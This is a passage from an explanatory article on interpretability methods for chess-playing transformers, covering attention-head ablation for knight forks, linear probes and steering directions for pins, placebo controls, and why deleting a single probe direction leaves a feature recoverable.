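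The later paper partly addresses the last two points. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* removes each of the 128 heads of a 23-million-parameter Maia-3 in turn, at 19 skill levels from 700 to 2500 Elo. On knight forks, two heads, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, become four to eight times more influential as the skill level rises. Together, they account for 30 per cent of the effect of all heads at 2500. At low skill levels, a head in layer 2 contributes most, whether the fork is by a pawn, bishop, knight or rook. A name based on one model at one skill level may therefore not fit the heads that matter in other models or at other levels.

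The paper also gives some evidence that a fork is more than the sum of its parts. For each kind of move, it averages the layers of the heads that matter, weighting each head by how much removing it changes the move's logit. Between 700 and 2500 Elo, this average moves 0.86 layers deeper for knight forks, which is more than the shifts for the check alone (0.40) and the attack on the queen alone (0.34) combined.

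This comparison understates the excess. The network's best alternative to the knight fork also moves about 0.3 layers deeper, so part of the shift is unrelated to forks. Adding the shifts for the check and the queen attack counts that part twice. Without the double counting, the expected shift for the fork is about 0.44 layers, roughly half the observed value.

This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result. One study tests whether scores add up at a single skill level, and the other measures how far the computation moves through the layers as skill changes. The average depth can shift when the influence of different heads changes, even if the final scores still add up. The models also differ, so neither result settles whether Maia-3 has a separate representation of forks.

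### Pins in a transformer without search

For pins, the detector is a trained linear probe. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (ICML 2026) studies absolute pins in a 270-million-parameter transformer from Ruoss et al. (2024). The transformer estimates a move's value by choosing among ranges of winning chances, called buckets. To play, it scores each legal move separately and picks the best.

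The probe identified pins much more accurately than three baselines: the raw board, an untrained network and random labels. The abstract doesn't give the accuracy or any other figures. The hypothetical "rook faces king" probe would probably beat these baselines too.

The study then changed the activations along a "pin direction". Like the vector that Karvonen used to make Chess-GPT play better, it is in outline a difference between two averages:

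d = average of *z* over pinned positions − average of *z* over unpinned positions

Moving the activations along *d* clearly shifted the predicted values. Without further controls, this shift would look like evidence that the network uses its representation of pins to evaluate positions.

Two controls weakened this interpretation. A change of the same size along a different direction, one for a king in line with an enemy bishop, rook or queen, affected the output more. The pin intervention also often changed the predicted bucket but rarely changed the recommended move.

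### What a placebo direction adds

The alignment direction serves as a placebo. It disturbs the network by the same amount but relates to a neighbouring concept, not to the pin. If only the pin information affected the output, the placebo should have had little effect.

A more common control is to add a random direction of the same length. Like random negatives for probes, most random directions are too easy to beat. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given direction, so adding it barely changes the components the network relies on. If the pin direction has a larger effect than a random one, that shows it is not arbitrary, but the effect could still come from alignment, a crowded board or an exposed king rather than pins, since all of these may differ between the two averages in *d*.

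When Jiao and colleagues amplified features in Maia-2, they used random features as a control, which has the same weakness. Another of their experiments came closer to a placebo. They retrained only the network's last layer to find the best move, with a separate version for each chess concept. A version lost much of its advantage on positions with a different concept, which shows some specificity that a comparison with random features could not show.

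In the pin study, the placebo direction was also nearly orthogonal to the pin direction, so moving the activations along one hardly changes the reading along the other. The placebo's larger effect therefore can't have come from accidentally adding the pin signal.

This near-orthogonality is a little surprising. Every absolute pin includes an alignment between the king and an attacker, so the average difference between pins and ordinary negatives should contain a good deal of alignment. Many of the negatives may also have had an alignment, which would largely cancel it out of *d*. Alternatively, the comparison used to find the placebo direction may have removed whatever that direction shared with pins.

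The pin probe can respond to alignment even if its direction is orthogonal to the alignment direction. Suppose the pin probe reads one activation and the alignment probe reads another, so that their directions are orthogonal. If both activations rise whenever a rook faces the king, the pin probe will still fire on positions that only look like pins. Whether the two readings occur together depends on the activations in actual positions as well as the angle between the directions.

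The false-positive test measures what the probe responds to by running it on boards with an alignment but no pin, whereas the placebo test measures what the later layers respond to by changing the activations. A probe could distinguish pins from alignments perfectly even if the later layers reacted more to alignments. A probe could also fire on every alignment, and the placebo test alone would not detect it.

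Edited boards would usefully supplement the placebo. A researcher could take pairs of boards, one with a pin and the other with an extra piece blocking the same line, and average the difference in activations to get a direction. Both boards contain the alignment, so it should mostly cancel out. The researcher could then compare the effect of intervening along this direction with the effect of editing the board. If blocking the line on the board lowers a move's predicted value by five points, a faithful intervention should lower it by about as much. If the intervention instead changes the values of many unrelated moves, it has affected more than the pin.

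### When the value changes but the move does not

An intervention can change a move's win-probability bucket without changing which move the network recommends. Suppose the buckets are one percentage point wide, and an intervention lowers the best move's chance of winning from 62 to 58 per cent and the second-best move's from 55 to 51. Both buckets change, but the recommended move stays the same. Counting changed buckets therefore overstates the intervention's effect on play.

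The stable recommendation doesn't prove that the network ignores pins, because in many positions with a pin, the best move doesn't depend on the pin. The network also scores only legal moves, so it doesn't need to rule out illegal moves by its own pinned pieces. A fairer test would use positions where breaking the pin on the board changes the best move, and measure how often the intervention produces the same change.

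Linear probes on Maia-2 can remain accurate while the network's choice of moves changes sharply. Jiao and colleagues kept the weights and positions fixed and changed only the player rating given to the network. Probes for 172 concepts were right about 96 per cent of the time, and a typical probe's accuracy varied by only about half a percentage point across 11 rating levels. But in positions chosen because the network blunders at low ratings and plays well at high ones, the network found the best move 14.4 per cent of the time in the lowest rating band and 89.4 per cent in the highest.

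The choice of positions explains part of that contrast, but not the stable probe accuracy. Because probe accuracy stayed stable, better readability can't explain the better moves. Retraining only the last layer raised the lowest figure to 82.8 per cent, so the earlier layers already contained most of the information needed to choose better moves, but the original last layer didn't turn it into the right move.

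### Why removing one direction settles little

Adding a pin signal tests whether it can change the output. Removing it seems to answer the other half of the question, whether the network needs it. The usual method takes the probe's weight vector, scales it to length 1, and subtracts the part of the activations that lies along it:

z′ = z − (z · w)w

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that a feature is usually still present in the network after an intervention meant to remove it. Researchers therefore can't safely conclude, as they often do, that the network needed the feature if performance falls, or that it made no use of the feature if performance doesn't fall.

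Suppose two activations both equal 1 when a piece is pinned and 0 otherwise, and the probe reads only the first. Removing the probe's direction sets the first activation to zero and disables the probe. The network's play then gets worse if the later layers used the first activation, and stays the same if they used the second. In both cases, a new probe can still read the pin from the second activation without any loss.

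Jiang checked this on small sequence models that track simple quantities, such as how deeply brackets are nested or whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. Jiang removed one direction from the activations, then trained a new probe on them. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. In a transformer that tracked nested brackets, removing the direction reduced the model's accuracy on the task by close to a third, but the new probe was still 100 per cent accurate.

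In the better procedure, the researcher trains a probe, removes its direction, trains another on what remains, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than chance. The researcher then removes all these directions together while the model runs, and compares the damage with the damage from removing the same number of random directions.

On two of Jiang's tasks, removing a single direction lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 per cent, which suggested that the models hardly used the information. But removing the full set of directions eliminated between 78 and 98 per cent of the models' advantage over guessing in nine of ten combinations of task and model. Removing random sets of the same size caused a loss of at most about 4 per cent.

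Removing many directions can damage a model whichever directions they are, so a comparison with random directions is needed. In the bracket task, the procedure reached its limit of 100 directions out of 128 without making the depth fully unreadable. Removing 100 random directions reduced the transformer's advantage over guessing by 59 per cent. The difference was much clearer at 32 directions, where removing the probe's directions reduced the advantage by 83 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for random ones.

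Jiang's results also help interpret another finding from the pin study, that the probe was most accurate at one layer and the intervention most effective at another. The same was true of a 9-million-parameter version of the chess network. In Jiang's larger models, which were pretrained on text, the layer where removing a direction did the most damage likewise came before the layer where the probe was most accurate. The best layer can also depend on chance, because when several layers reach 100 per cent, tiny differences between training runs determine which one counts as the peak. In one small model, the choice between two such layers changed the measured loss from about 13 per cent to zero.

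Interventions that add a signal have their own version of this problem. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that they can change the output through a pathway that is normally dormant. Suppose one activation is 1 for a pin and −1 otherwise, but the later layers ignore it. A second activation is always 0, but the later layers would respond if it changed. A researcher takes an unpinned position, at (−1, 0), and replaces its component along the diagonal (1, 1) with that of a pinned position, at (1, 0). The result is (0, 1). The output changes because the second activation has changed, but it looks as if the network normally uses the pin signal.

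The difference between averages is safer in this example because it points only along the first activation. But it is more prone to the problem found with the placebo, because it includes everything else that differs on average between pinned and unpinned positions.

Removing a whole attention head, as Litman did, differs from deleting a probe's direction because it takes away everything the head contributes. Other heads may supply similar information, though. Without head 5, the fork remained the top move in 38 of 100 positions, so the network could still find many forks. The head may have contributed in those 38 positions too, and the network may have kept some information about the fork in the other 62.

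A proper test of whether the model needs pin information would apply Jiang's procedure to the pin labels and compare the damage with that from two other deletions of the same size, one random and one targeting alignment. Even then, later layers could recompute the pins from the piece positions, if those survived in the activations.
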